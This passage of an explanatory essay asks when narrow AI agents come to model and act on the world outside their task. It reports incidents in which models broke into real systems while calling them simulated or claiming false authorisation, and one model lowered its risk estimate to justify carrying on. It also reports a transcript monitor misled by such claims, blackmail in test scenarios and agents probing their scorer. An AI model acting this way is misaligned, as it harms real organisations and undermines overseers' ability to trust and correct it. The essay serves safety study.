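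An agent that cared about harming real people and was simply mistaken about where it was would behave differently. Suppose such an agent assigns a value of 1 to success in the exercise and −50 to harming a real company. The attack is then worthwhile only if the chance that the company is real is below 2%. At one point, researchers asked Mythos 5 for this chance and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was carrying on, it revised the figure to 1% to 2% or less. With these invented values, the revision would make an unacceptable attack acceptable, although the model had received no new evidence about the company. An agent's concern for real people will not protect them much if it adjusts its beliefs to suit its plan.

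Beliefs about whether the situation was real seem to have mattered more for the other two models that Anthropic studied closely. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real, and never when the inserted sentence stated that the internet was simulated.

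Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company, but in 75% of its answers it wrongly claimed that it was authorised to access the company's systems. It did something to those systems in about 69% of reruns. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. So an agent can know that it is acting in the real world and still be wrong about a fact that makes its action harmful.

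Findings published on 23 October are worse for Mythos 5. Kumari reports that AISI repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might cause harm, and continued. In Anthropic's reruns from one point in that test, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Telling Mythos 5 the facts plainly stopped it from publishing the software package in the earlier experiment, but doesn't always stop it. Since the models behaved so differently, neither the instructions nor the internet connection can fully explain the behavior.

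A false description of the world can mislead other systems too. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The repeated claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor as well.

Newer models do better, though the evidence comes from simulations. In Anthropic's recreation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because that was true, we can't tell from these runs how often they would write the same about a real system.

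### When a model says it is being tested

Believing that a situation is a test can also have the opposite effect, making a model less likely to take harmful actions. In 2025, Anthropic studied what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own against its user's instructions. It found that leading models took harmful actions in made-up scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

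The two sets of results are consistent if a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. A model that suspects it is being tested on whether it will blackmail someone has a reason to behave well. In a hacking exercise, the task is to break into something, so a model that thinks the target is part of the exercise loses its main reason to hold back. We therefore cannot predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it thinks it is being tested.

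The gap between 55.1% and 6.5% in the 2025 comparison is also weaker evidence about cause than it looks, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said rather than controlling what it believed. A model that was already reluctant to blackmail anyone might have been more likely to call the scenario a test. The experiment with the research model avoids this problem because Anthropic inserted the statement, though a sentence in a model's reasoning may work more like an instruction than a belief.

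### Real resources for an imaginary exercise

The incidents also show a model acquiring real resources for a goal that concerned only a fictional company. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. Its first attempts to get an email address required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. Omohundro's chess robot seeks money and computing power for the same sort of reason. Mythos 5 often described what it was collecting as simulated, but the accounts and credentials were real and gave it real access.

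The trading program accumulated cash in a similar way, but Mythos 5 sought such things only as far as the exercise seemed to require. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task. When Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. That is evidence against a general drive for power in these models, but they still broke into organisations.

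Unlike a chess engine, none of these language models was a domain-restricted agent. They could represent companies, the internet and the people who use it, and they had tools that worked on all of them. The incidents show what can happen when an agent treats part of the outside world as part of its domain, but they aren't evidence of how an agent would behave if it couldn't represent the outside world.

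In the earlier notation, where d is the state of the domain and w is everything outside it, the environment's transition function determines what happens to w, given d, w and the chosen action. That function doesn't depend on the agent's reward or model. Restricting the reward to an imagined domain can therefore affect w only by changing which action the agent chooses. An instruction to publish a package has the same effect on the computers that install it whether the agent calls them real or simulated.

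Turner's AI in a separate universe could not harm the people in the other half because none of its actions could reach them. The prompts in Anthropic's tests described such a separation, but the network didn't provide it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, even with the same models and instructions. AISI deliberately left the connection open in its test, so any protection had to come from the model's own restraint or from limits on its actions. Developers can impose such limits without determining what a model believes. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, because the filters respond to the hacking itself.

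## How does a learned model come to contain more than its domain?

The programmer of a chess engine decides exactly what its search tree contains. A developer who trains a planning model has much less control over what the model represents, because that depends on the training data and on what the training rewards. The model may come to represent things outside the domain its developers intended, such as the power supply or the people nearby, which we can call a leak.

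A leak gives the planner a reason to interfere with an outside variable only if the model represents that variable, predicts that the agent's actions can change it, and predicts that changing it would affect the reward.

Suppose a program schedules jobs on a company's computers and earns a reward of 1 for each job that finishes. Its developers want a model of the jobs and the machines, so they train one to predict the next line of old logs. The lines look slightly different when a human operator is on duty, and the model learns to represent whether the operator is there. If the operator works fixed hours and never touches the jobs, this information doesn't affect any of the program's decisions.

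Now suppose alerts bring the operator in. The program could keep the operator away by sending fewer alerts, but it gains nothing by doing so if the operator leaves the jobs alone. If the operator cancels some jobs but works fixed hours, the program still can't influence the operator, but it can plan around the shifts, much as the chess program that knew about the caretaker chose the shorter line.

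The program has a reason to interfere only if alerts bring the operator in and the operator cancels jobs. Let w be 1 when the operator is on duty and 0 otherwise, and compare two actions, a and b, that have the same direct effect on the jobs. The predicted gain from choosing a is

[P(w = 1 | a) − P(w = 1 | b)] × [V(1) − V(0)]

where V(1) and V(0) are the numbers of jobs the model expects to finish with and without the operator. Say it expects 6 with the operator and 10 without, and that suppressing alerts lowers the chance of the operator being there from 0.9 to 0.5. The gain is (−0.4) × (−4), or 1.6 jobs, so the program would give up one finished job to suppress alerts. If either bracket is zero, there is no gain, however well the model represents the operator. A gain smaller than the cost of the action changes nothing either, which is why the machine with the off switch ignored it at probabilities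 below about 0.21.

### Data carry traces of their causes

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest early evidence of leaks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network correctly identified which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

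That information was very useful for predicting who had pneumonia. The researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University, where the difference between New York and the NIH didn't help.

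*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) reports a trace that is harder to explain. Networks could identify patients' self-reported race, which radiologists don't know how to do, with scores of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Predicting race from body mass index, one possible explanation, scored only 0.55. The researchers had trained these networks to predict race, so the result shows that the images contain this information but not that a network trained for something else would use it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found that networks trained to detect disease also encode such information, and that some use it as a shortcut.

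A network that only labels images has no actions, so it can't affect where patients are scanned. But a planner could use the pneumonia network as its model, choose where to scan each patient, and get more reward when the predicted chance of disease is low. It would send everyone to the NIH, because the network associates NIH images with a chance of about 1%. Moving a patient doesn't cure pneumonia, but the planner treats the correlation the network learned as an effect of its own action. Like the machine that guarded a nonexistent switch, it would interfere with an outside variable for no benefit.

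Models can also learn from traces in data much more abstract than X-rays. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an experiment by other researchers in which a language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model was trained only on lists of moves, but it came to represent the positions of the pieces. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so the model was using it. The board is part of the domain, so this wasn't a leak, but a model could come to represent an outside cause in a similar way. For example, if a website restarted its server every night and cut off the games in progress, representing the time of the restart would help a model predict when those games end. MuZero learned from games against itself, in which nothing like this happened.

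### Inferring what developers leave out

Developers could try to prevent leaks by deleting outside facts from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tests whether language models can work out a deleted fact from what remains. In one of its five tasks, the researchers further trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a made-up name. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

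A city 344 km from London lies on a circle around London. Its distance from Madrid narrows the location to at most two points, and its distance from Berlin settles which one. A model identified the city even though these distances were scattered over separate training examples. Other models, trained on the results of single coin flips, could report whether the coin was biased. The ability isn't reliable, particularly when smaller models must infer complicated facts, but developers can't assume that a fact is gone from a model just because no training document states it.

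Leaving a whole subject out of the training data can work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the filtered knowledge but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. However, they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so filtering protects much less if a model can search for documents.

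These results are compatible because anyone who knows the distances can work out the city, so removing its name removed very little information. General writing about medicine presumably doesn't let a reader work out the details of a specialised subject. Withholding facts works best when nothing left in the data depends on them.

If a coupling operated while the domain data were being collected, the data contain its effects. Suppose the scheduler's developers delete every mention of the operator from the logs. The logs still contain long jobs that stopped halfway, mostly on weekday afternoons. A good enough model could infer that something stops long jobs at those times, and with the right actions it could learn what makes this less likely, even if it never learned that a person was responsible. A coupling that never operated during data collection leaves no such trace, so the data give the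 model no grounds to represent it, and the model would be unprepared if the coupling operated later.

### What robust competence requires

An agent may also need to represent outside variables to do its job well. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this claim about causal models. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In their set-up, an agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things went.

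The agent then has to cope with changes to the environment. A change might fix a variable at some value, transform it by a set rule, or hide some of what the agent usually sees. It might also be a random choice among such changes. The agent knows which change is in force. Its regret is how much less expected utility its policy achieves than the best policy for the changed environment.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model in which the error in each probability is at most γ(δ). This bound is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The result holds for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the environment.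 The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room warm as long as its output controls a heater. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it makes a cold room colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after every such rewiring would need to track what each device does.

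The other example is an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures only bacterial infections, treatment B cures only viral ones, and a share p of infections is normally bacterial. In a simulation, a tester leaves each patient as they are with probability q and otherwise makes the infection viral. The chance of a bacterial infection is then pq, so an agent with no regret chooses A when pq is above 1/2 and B when it is below. If the agent switches treatments at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. An agent that was wrong about p would switch at the wrong point and cure fewer patients. The proof repeats this calculation, one probability at a time, until it has recovered the whole model.

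The recovered model doesn't cover everything. In Richens and Everitt's example with six environment variables, the theorem doesn't require the agent to know anything about the one that has no influence on the utility. It does require the agent to know about a variable that affects the utility but that the agent never observes. So the model must include a variable from outside the domain if that variable is coupled to the domain and the agent copes with changes to it. But the theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to all the environment variables. A chess program that is never tested with power cuts can play perfect chess without satisfying that assumption.

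The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. The scheduling example meets this assumption when the operator cancels jobs but works fixed hours. So the theorem can imply that an agent knows about an outside variable and its link to reward, but not that the agent knows how to change the variable. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to agents whose actions do change the environment, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

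### What general competence requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues prove a result about agents that can pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent always sees the state, and that every state can be reached from every other.

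Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. For n above 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever works with probability P, and the agent must press it ten times. It can bet in advance on at most r successes or on more than r. If P is 0.7, the best choice is "more than r" for every r up to 6 and "at most r" from 7 upwards. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range.

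Under this bound, even an agent that often fails long tasks must have an accurate model. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on sequences of 201 sub-goals must encode a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. With 5,001 sub-goals, the error falls to about 0.014. The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still close on average.

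The bound gives much less information about rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1%, and an agent handles 201 sub-goals and does at least 90% as well as possible, the bound allows an error of up to 1.05 percentage points. A model that assigned the event zero probability would therefore satisfy the bound. Many of the outside events that matter for safety, such as an operator stepping in, may be at least this rare.

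The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent can't leave a terminal state. The result therefore doesn't imply that a general agent has to model being switched off for good, although it could apply to a temporary power cut. This gap matters because shutdown is the standard example in the power-seeking theorems.

An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model either. The researchers prove that such an agent's optimal choices reveal nothing about the size of the transition probabilities. The agent can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

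Neither theorem implies that the agent plans with the model an observer recovers. Levine makes this point about the 2024 result, which shows what the agent's behaviour implies about the environment but not whether the agent represents the environment internally. The 2025 paper has the same limitation. For example, a scheduler could have learned a habit of sending fewer alerts before long jobs. Its habits might reveal a lot about the operator even if it never compared predictions about the operator. The conditions for a leak to matter apply to the model the agent uses to compare plans, so we would also need to look inside the agent to check whether they hold.

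### What competence in one domain requires

How much of the world an agent has to model depends on its tasks. In an example from *General agents contain world models*, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to find an engineer. The task therefore puts a person in the robot's domain, though its developers may think of it as a robot that deals with machines.

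*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the most useful answer for an agent competent only within a domain. Its results cover agents that choose partly at random, see only part of the environment and do well only on average. Nayebi tests the agent with bets about what it would observe after a given sequence of actions, and proves that an agent with low average regret must make the distinctions that matter for those bets. The agent needn't make any distinction that the bets don't test.

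Variables outside the domain can still matter to tests that are only about the domain. Suppose the scheduler's screen looks the same on two mornings, but messages from the night before imply that the operator will come in on one of them. In the test, the program bets on whether a long job will finish. The chance that it finishes is 0.8 without the operator and 0.2 with the operator. If the program's memory keeps no trace of the messages, it has to bet the same way on both mornings, so it bets wrong on one of them. A wrong bet succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, a loss of 75%, so the average loss over the two mornings is at least 37.5%.

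The average loss from ignoring the operator depends on how common comparisons like this one are. If they make up 5% of Nayebi's comparisons, the loss is at least 1.9%. If they make up only one in 10,000, the guaranteed loss is about 0.004%. An agent that comes within 1% of the best possible performance must therefore keep track of the operator in the first case, but could ignore the operator in the second. So competence in a domain can require a model to represent something outside it, but only if the outside variable changes the answers to questions about the domain by enough, and often enough, that ignoring it would noticeably worsen performance.

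Even then, the agent may need only a crude version of the outside variable. The scheduler has to distinguish "long jobs will probably stop today" from "long jobs will probably finish today", but its model doesn't need to include the operator. If the scheduler's actions can change which of these is true, that distinction is enough to give it a reason to act.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that can carry out a particular set of intentions. They prove that such agents must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of only some actions or predicts only some parts of the state. For example, a robot needs to predict what happens if it picks up a block when its gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is on the other side of the room.

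Khetarpal and colleagues also found that partial models helped in practice. In their experiments with a robot arm on a tabletop, a search limited to the relevant actions had fewer options to examine and earned more reward than one that used a full model. This gives developers a reason besides safety to keep planning narrow. But their method narrows only the search. The language model they used to select the actions and predict the results still contained whatever it had learned from its training text.

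*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, for any goal whose reward isn't the same everywhere. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits. A complete table of where each action leads from each state would take about 40,000 bits, even if the environment were deterministic. One goal therefore requires only about a twentieth of the information in the table. But the calculation doesn't identify which information the policy contains, so it can't rule out that some of it concerns the world outside the domain.

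### Models that predict only reward

Developers can push a model to contain less by training it to predict only what the planner needs, which lets it discard everything else. DeepMind did this with MuZero.

Suppose the walls around the scheduler may be white or grey, the operator present or absent, and the fuse intact or blown, which makes eight possible situations. A model that has to reproduce pictures of the room must distinguish all eight if all three features are visible. A model that predicts only the number of finished jobs can treat two situations as one if every sequence of actions would lead to the same rewards in both. If only the fuse affects the jobs, this model needs to distinguish only two situations.

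Training a model to predict reward discards outside variables that can't affect the domain or the reward, but a planner would have no reason to interfere with those anyway. It tends to keep the outside variables that are linked to reward. For example, if the operator cancels jobs, the model has to keep track of the operator to predict the reward well.

Whether the planner can exploit what is left depends on the actions in the training data. If alerts brought the operator in during data collection, and the data include the alerts, the model can learn that sending fewer alerts leads to more finished jobs. If the operator's hours never varied with anything the program did, the model has no evidence that the program can influence them.

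The reward can also bring parts of the world outside the domain into the model. If the box-packing robot's reward is its counter's reading, and the counter sometimes failed during training, a model must represent the counter's state to predict reward accurately, but not to predict the number of boxes actually packed.

Training on reward also doesn't guarantee that a model will discard details that don't affect reward. Representing the colour of the walls doesn't make a network worse at predicting rewards, so training doesn't push the network to drop that detail unless the developers penalise extra detail. To prove that two competent agents make exactly the same distinctions, Nayebi has to assume that both have minimal memories, with no distinctions beyond those the tests require. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption.

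*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) removes one argument for keeping the extra detail. It considers a system that tries to pick the best of several options by predicting the outcome of each. The prediction uses only information the system already has, so it adds no new evidence. If that information gives the most promising option a 70% chance of being the best, simulation cannot make the system right more than 70% of the time in such cases. The proof compares ways of deciding that use the same information, not networks of the same size, so a detailed simulation may still help a limited network make better use of what it knows.

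Developers will often also want the extra detail because a model that keeps only what affects its current reward is of little use for a new task. If the company later asks the scheduler to also save electricity, the scheduler will need information about the air conditioning, which it may have discarded. The wider the range of tasks, the more of the world is linked to reward in at least one of them. So reward prediction probably won't keep a model narrow once its range of tasks widens.

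### A narrow task for a broad model

Many developers now give narrow tasks to a language model that already represents much of the world, instead of building a narrow model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while doing such a task, a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked, not to steal the answers.

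The scorer was outside the exercise but was obviously linked to success in it. The agents could represent the scorer and had tools to look for information about it. Knowing how it worked could help them choose what to submit, so they could benefit without changing it. An outside variable can therefore give an agent a reason to act on the world even if the agent can only learn about the variable and not change it.

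Levine adds that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. If so, many of the agents may not have worked out for themselves that the site was worth attacking. One agent whose model made the connection could have been enough to involve hundreds of others.

We can't tell from the incident whether a narrow model would develop the same interest. These models had learned about software, tests and scoring long before the exercise began, so they didn't need to pick this up from the task. The exercise also rewarded breaking into computers, which made attacking another system a small step. And the investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence of why they acted, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. A better test would be to train models from scratch on data from one domain, include traces of the scorer in only some of the data sets, and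 compare what the resulting agents do with the same tools.

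## Can training reach outside the model when planning does not?

Planning compares predicted results inside a model, so a planner has no reason to influence a variable its model leaves out. But developers often train an agent by selection, trying out many versions and keeping or strengthening whatever scores best. Anything in the environment that affects the scores then affects which version survives, even if no version represents it.

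Suppose the earlier machine, whose planning model omits its off switch, could work equally well in any of 50 spots, one of which blocks the switch. The model predicts the same total for every spot, so the planner has no reason to prefer that one. A developer then builds 50 copies, each with a fixed habit of working in a different spot, and runs each copy many times for 20 steps. The copy that blocks the switch earns 1 per step, for a total of 20, while the others face a 0.1 chance of shutdown after each step and average about 8.8. If the developer keeps the best copy, the result is a machine that blocks its off switch, although its model still omits the switch and the developer may not know why that spot was better.

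### A circuit that depended on its chip

Two experiments with electronic hardware show selection at work in systems that don't plan. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip made of small cells that a computer can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. He wanted a circuit that would put out a steady 5 volts for one of two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit had to consist of 100 cells that each react within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought this couldn't be done.

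Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which described a circuit. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task without any visible error. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

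Thompson traced the wiring to see which cells mattered and found that only about half had any path to the output. A program then fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one fixed if the score didn't fall. Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for effects too small for the program to detect. The working circuit used only 32 cells. Some of them had no path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson thought they might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

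The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during the experiment. When Thompson heated it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

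Engineers normally describe such a chip as a set of logic gates, each with an output of 0 or 1. In that description, a cell with no path to the circuit's output can't affect it. A designer who planned with that description would never have used those cells, but selection on the real chip could use them because they changed the score.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolved circuit that depended on something outside its circuit board. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

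A network of transistors rarely oscillates by chance, and early attempts that rewarded only oscillation failed. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise, so that selection could favor some circuits before any oscillated. In 10 of 20 runs, this produced an oscillator within 1% of the target rate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the signal stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very weak signal could change the voltage. The circuit was so sensitive that its output voltage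 rose when someone held a hand near it, and fell again if that person was earthed. The paper doesn't report switching the computers off, which would have tested the signal's source more directly.

Other circuits in the same laboratory depended on other equipment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave current a path to 0 volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

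### Why a simulator would not have found them

A circuit simulator calculates voltages from equations for the components that a programmer has listed. If no equation includes the computer across the room, moving it doesn't change any circuit's score, so selection can't favour a circuit that picks up its signals. Bird and Layzell argue that this limit applies to all simulations, because the programmer has to specify in advance which features of the world can affect the system and how.

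The circuit that relied on the oscilloscope worked in simulation only because someone had already discovered the dependence and added the oscilloscope as a resistor. One of the other successful oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the real circuit. Selection in a simulator can't exploit a coupling that the simulator leaves out, though it can still exploit the simulator's mistakes, as the aircraft-braking program did.

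The radio circuit depended on the computers but did nothing to them. To see when selection also favours influencing an outside variable, let w be that variable and θ a candidate, such as a circuit or a set of habits. The candidate's average score is

S(θ) = Σ P(w | θ) × S(θ, w), added up over the possible values of w

A candidate can score well by doing better than others for given values of w, as the radio did with the signals in the room, or by making favourable values of w more likely, as the copy in front of the switch did. Selection favours both in the same way. A planner relies on its own estimates of these effects, so a variable missing from its model drops out of its calculation, but scores in a real trial reflect the actual effects.

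### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that influence the outside variables on which their scores depend. For example, a news website's recommender might be scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a learner's behaviour causes in the data it receives.

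The experiments tested which training methods lead a learner to exploit shifts it causes in its own data when its designers don't intend it to. In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, then A will be exactly 0 at the next step and easy to predict. A learner that exploits this accepts a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

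The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step. But an agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to 0, so the agent was supposed to care only about the current reward and therefore defect. It failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

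Simple learning algorithms passed both tests, but the results changed when the researchers added an outer loop, which adjusts the learning process according to how well the learners do. Their main example was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, these learners often failed. If one learner in a population always cooperates and another always defects, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector −1/2 when they are compared, so the training is more likely to copy the cooperator, even if neither learner looks ahead.

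Failures were more common when the comparisons were more frequent, and they occurred even with a comparison after every step. So a longer horizon in the outer loop can't fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between past and present behavior, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now collecting the benefit.

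They tested the two explanations separately. When the outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents also cooperated, but only if the algorithm added up rewards over more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in those runs. It mostly tried defecting when it had already been defecting, which earned −1/2, and mostly tried cooperating when it had already been cooperating, which earned 0. Its estimates for the two moves therefore stayed close together. Setting the discount rate to 0 doesn't guarantee that training ignores later effects, even though it limits what the agent is meant to optimise.

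Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who didn't like what they saw became less likely to return. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. This suggests a learner must be fairly good at its task before selection can act on such effects. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can show what an outer loop does when that influence exists, but not how strongly real recommenders change their users.

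The proposed remedy was to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's investment in one copy benefits whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures in the two tests to near the level of simple learners, although in one setting the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work well for the recommender.

### Evidence from language models

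More recent work confirms that language models change the data they later receive, but it does not show that training selects for this effect. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people change how they write prompts to get better results, and that they are less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. The model's answers therefore affect which requests it gets next.

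*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies models trained on text that earlier models wrote. The quality and diversity of the text can decline, and its political lean can grow, shrink or reverse. The size of these changes depends on the original human text. For example, losses were larger when that text had a more varied vocabulary and smaller when it was of higher quality. But these shifts could occur without selection, meaning even if nobody compared models by how well they did on the data they had helped to create. To show selection, researchers would need to test whether models scored partly on users' later behaviour change their users more than otherwise similar models that aren't scored that way.

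The earlier finding that reasoning training increased specification gaming is closer to evidence of selection, but the researchers didn't measure whether the models learned to change their later inputs.

### Which training processes favour power?

Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem covers optimal policies and leaves learned policies to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses learned policies. It treats training as a procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy. The procedure is retargetable if every parameter that leads to one set of outcomes has n rearrangements of its own that lead to a second set. At least n times as many rearrangements then favour the second set as favour the first.

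The Pac-Man example has three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these in six ways. A system that picks the ending with the most reward chooses death in two cases and fruit in four. A system that picks death whatever the rewards is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The procedure doesn't have to involve planning. At the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go down a ladder or take one of four other actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that tries the actions, records their rewards and ends up choosing the best. They prove that, across rearrangements of the rewards, it is four times as likely to learn one of the other four actions as to learn to go down. But if going down is the only way to survive, this tendency gets the player killed. The result therefore depends heavily on what the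 rewards are attached to. If they depend on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps, an ideal optimiser would leave the first room under most reward functions, because far more screens are reachable outside it.

A real learning algorithm has to get out of the first room during training before rewards elsewhere can influence its policy. DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave that room, so developers can't retarget it to leave. If an algorithm can reach a sword in another room, swapping the rewards for the sword and a key in the first room can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

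The outcomes in this theorem are the events that occur when the trained policy runs in a specified environment. If the policy is trained in a game, the outcomes are game events, such as entering another room, and the theorem implies nothing about the computer's power supply. For a robot trained in a real factory, the outcomes can include someone switching it off. Even if the robot's rewards depend only on finished jobs, most of those jobs may require it to stay on, so most rewards could favour habits that prevent shutdown. For this to happen, training would have to include both shutdowns and some behaviour that affects them, and a factory simulator with no off switch would include neither.

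### Trained agents in new situations

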